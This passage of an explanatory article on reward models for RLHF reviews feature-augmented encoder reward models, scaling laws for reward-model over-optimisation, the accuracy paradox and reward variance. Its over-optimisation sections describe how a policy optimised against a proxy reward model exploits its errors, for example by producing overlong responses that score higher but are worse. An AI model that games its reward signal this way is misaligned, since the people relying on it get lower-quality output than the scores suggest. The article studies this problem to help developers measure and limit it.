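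The score is a weighted sum of the summary vector, the four features, and terms that combine the two. These combined terms let a feature count differently in different contexts, so a refusal could raise the score after a dangerous request and lower it after a harmless one. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and updates the encoder through LoRA. The best of the ten models they tried was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, version 2, which gave these results on HH-RLHF:

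| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.72 |
| Text and refusal marker | 0.74 |
| Text and length | 0.75 |
| Text and similarity | 0.77 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.78 |
| Text and all four features | 0.83 |

With 8,550 test pairs, sampling error is about one point, so chance can't explain an 11-point gain. But there is reason to doubt the gain, because annotator disagreement usually limits accuracy on older datasets to between 60% and 70%, far below the 83% here.

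The features also hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses. In Oprea and Bâra's analysis, chosen responses are on average 16 characters longer, out of more than 900. Refusal rates are 72% to 73% in both groups, and the similarity distributions are nearly identical. Oprea and Bâra suggest that features that are weak alone become useful in combination, which is possible for refusals, as the example above shows. But DeBERTa takes the whole response as input and could detect a refusal or a long answer without these features. Only the toxicity classifier clearly adds outside knowledge, though most responses in both groups score close to zero for toxicity.

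All ten models, from a 70-million-parameter decoder to one with 7 billion, gained between 7 and 11 points, and the most accurate model gained the most. This pattern is also strange, because one would expect hand-made features to help weak models more than strong ones, which can already extract the same information from the text.

Leakage from the test data is a possible explanation, and Oprea and Bâra report no check for it. Their training and test sets match the dataset's own split in size, and they found no duplicate rows, but they don't say whether the same conversation can appear in both sets. OpenAssistant had also trained version 2 on HH-RLHF beforehand, and it is unclear whether that training included any test pairs. If it did, that could raise the text-only accuracy, but it alone wouldn't explain why the features add so much.

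A quick way to check is to fit a logistic regression on the four feature differences, without any text. If the features are as uninformative as the analysis suggests, it should score only slightly above 50%. If it scores much higher, the way the program computes the features reveals the label. Until someone runs this check or repeats the study, I wouldn't count on a gain of that size.

### Over-optimisation

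So far the responses have been fixed. Once a developer starts selecting or training for high scores, the process also favours responses that the reward model overrates. At first, true quality rises with the score. Later, more and more of the improvement in score comes from overrated responses, and true quality levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it first in a systematic way. Asking people to judge every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model:

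1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defines true quality.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scores higher.
3. The researchers train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.
4. They optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and track the gold score.

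To put the two methods on one scale, they use the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original one, and write d for its square root. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score, measured from the original model's average, then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

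R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

The derivative of the first formula is zero at d = α/(2β), where quality peaks with a gain of α²/(4β). The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical reward models with α = 1, a stronger one with β = 0.25 and a weaker one with β = 0.40.

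| N | d | Gain with the stronger model | Gain with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The weaker model is almost as good as the stronger one at picking the best of four responses (N = 4). Its benefit peaks at about N = 12 and is nearly gone by N = 1,000, while the stronger model's peaks at about N = 150 and then declines slowly. A small reward model can therefore be adequate for choosing among a few responses but poor for choosing among many, and a test at one value of N won't show how well it works at others.

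In the experiments, larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and only β changed. The gold score then peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Running four passes over the same data instead of one didn't change the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. This suggests that a developer with a small encoder and a small budget should collect more pairs before trying more passes. Larger language models gained less from the same proxy, but they didn't over-optimise it more.

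Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO had an effect like stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone would waste effort without doing harm. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a response scores x above average, its expected quality is above average by

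x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If noise and quality have equal variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 1.5 points better than average. If the noise has four times the variance of quality, the expected gain is only 0.6 points. But expected quality always rises with the score, so this kind of error can't explain a decline in quality.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow in the direction of optimisation. For example, longer responses may be better within the usual range of lengths, and a reward model that learns this from its training pairs correctly scores them higher. Optimisation then produces responses longer than any in the training data, where extra length lowers quality but still raises the score.

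Gao and colleagues' proxies cover the sizes of DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3-large, but all are decoders from the GPT-3 family. The gold model shares that design, so the proxies may share some of its blind spots, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is with human judges. The researchers also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this held across architectures, which none of the studies covered here tested, an encoder's held-out loss would be a good guide to how hard one can optimise against it.

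*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, twice as well as a simple quadratic curve did.

There is less evidence on how encoder reward models withstand optimisation. When Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large to pick the best of N = 64 responses, the selected responses were better than ordinary ones under at least one type of evaluation, so over-optimisation hadn't cancelled the benefit at N = 64. They tested no other value of N with this model. A developer can measure how response quality changes with N by selecting the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses to the same prompts and having people or a much stronger model judge the selected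 responses.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained against moderately accurate encoder reward models were better than those trained against the most accurate ones.

The researchers used Longformers, encoders for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, as reward models. Separate models judged an answer's relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers saved each model at different points in its training, which gave them a range of accuracies, such as 49% to 69% for relevance and 64% to 77% for factuality. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions.

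The evidence for the conclusion is fairly weak. Three other reward models, not people, judged the answers, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%. They are hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so they could easily miss a real improvement or reward a false one.

For each task, Chen and colleagues compared the best-performing reward model with the most accurate one, but the two could differ by chance alone. If ten reward models were equally good for training and their results differed only by chance, one of the nine less accurate models would perform best 90% of the time. The paper lists a single random seed and gives no error bars, so we can't tell whether the result reflects chance or a real effect.

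Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward models that trained better language models gave more varied rewards. That was true for relevance and completeness, but for factuality the best-performing reward model gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one. Their explanation may still be close to the right one, which a later paper works out mathematically.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training slows down when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model is likely to write to a prompt. The proof uses reward variance, which is the variance of these scores for one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses, whereas accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

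Responses A, B and C in the worked example score 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5. The variance of these scores is 1.09 if a language model writes each response a third of the time, but only 0.20 if it writes A half the time, B 49% of the time and C 1% of the time. The same reward model gives a weaker training signal in the second case, because the scores of A and B are much closer to each other than either is to the score of C. This is why the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

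The paper proves that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so it shows a general tendency rather than actual training times.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a decoder, as the language model and ArmoRM as the gold standard. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, whose responses Pythia had written, and pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a sixth model with perfect accuracy and low variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. They put all of the models on the same scale so that the variances below can be compared.

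| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the gold scores. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

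After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true quality at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, mostly because the researchers had deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. All of these figures are rough because there were so few reward models.

High reward variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with published reward models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every language model. The score it assigned rose the most during training, but true quality didn't, because the reward model was too inaccurate. For best-of-N, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

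Reward variance is one possible explanation for the encoder results of Chen and colleagues. For relevance, their PPO set-up gave a reward of 0.3 when the reward model classified text as relevant and −0.3 when it didn't. The variance is 0.09 if half the text is classified as relevant, but only 0.017 if 95% is. A classifier can become more accurate by learning that most text is relevant, but its rewards then hardly vary. We don't know whether this happened, and the factuality results don't fit this explanation well.

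The first and fifth rows of the table are the most useful for someone training a small encoder. The reward model trained without on-policy pairs was 13 points better on UltraFeedback but 7 points worse on the responses it would have to judge, so selecting by the public benchmark would have favoured the wrong model. Its variance was also half as large. These results come from decoders, but the argument doesn't depend on the direction of attention, so the same should hold for encoders. It is therefore worth collecting at least some preference pairs from the language model that the encoder will score, and holding some of them back for testing.
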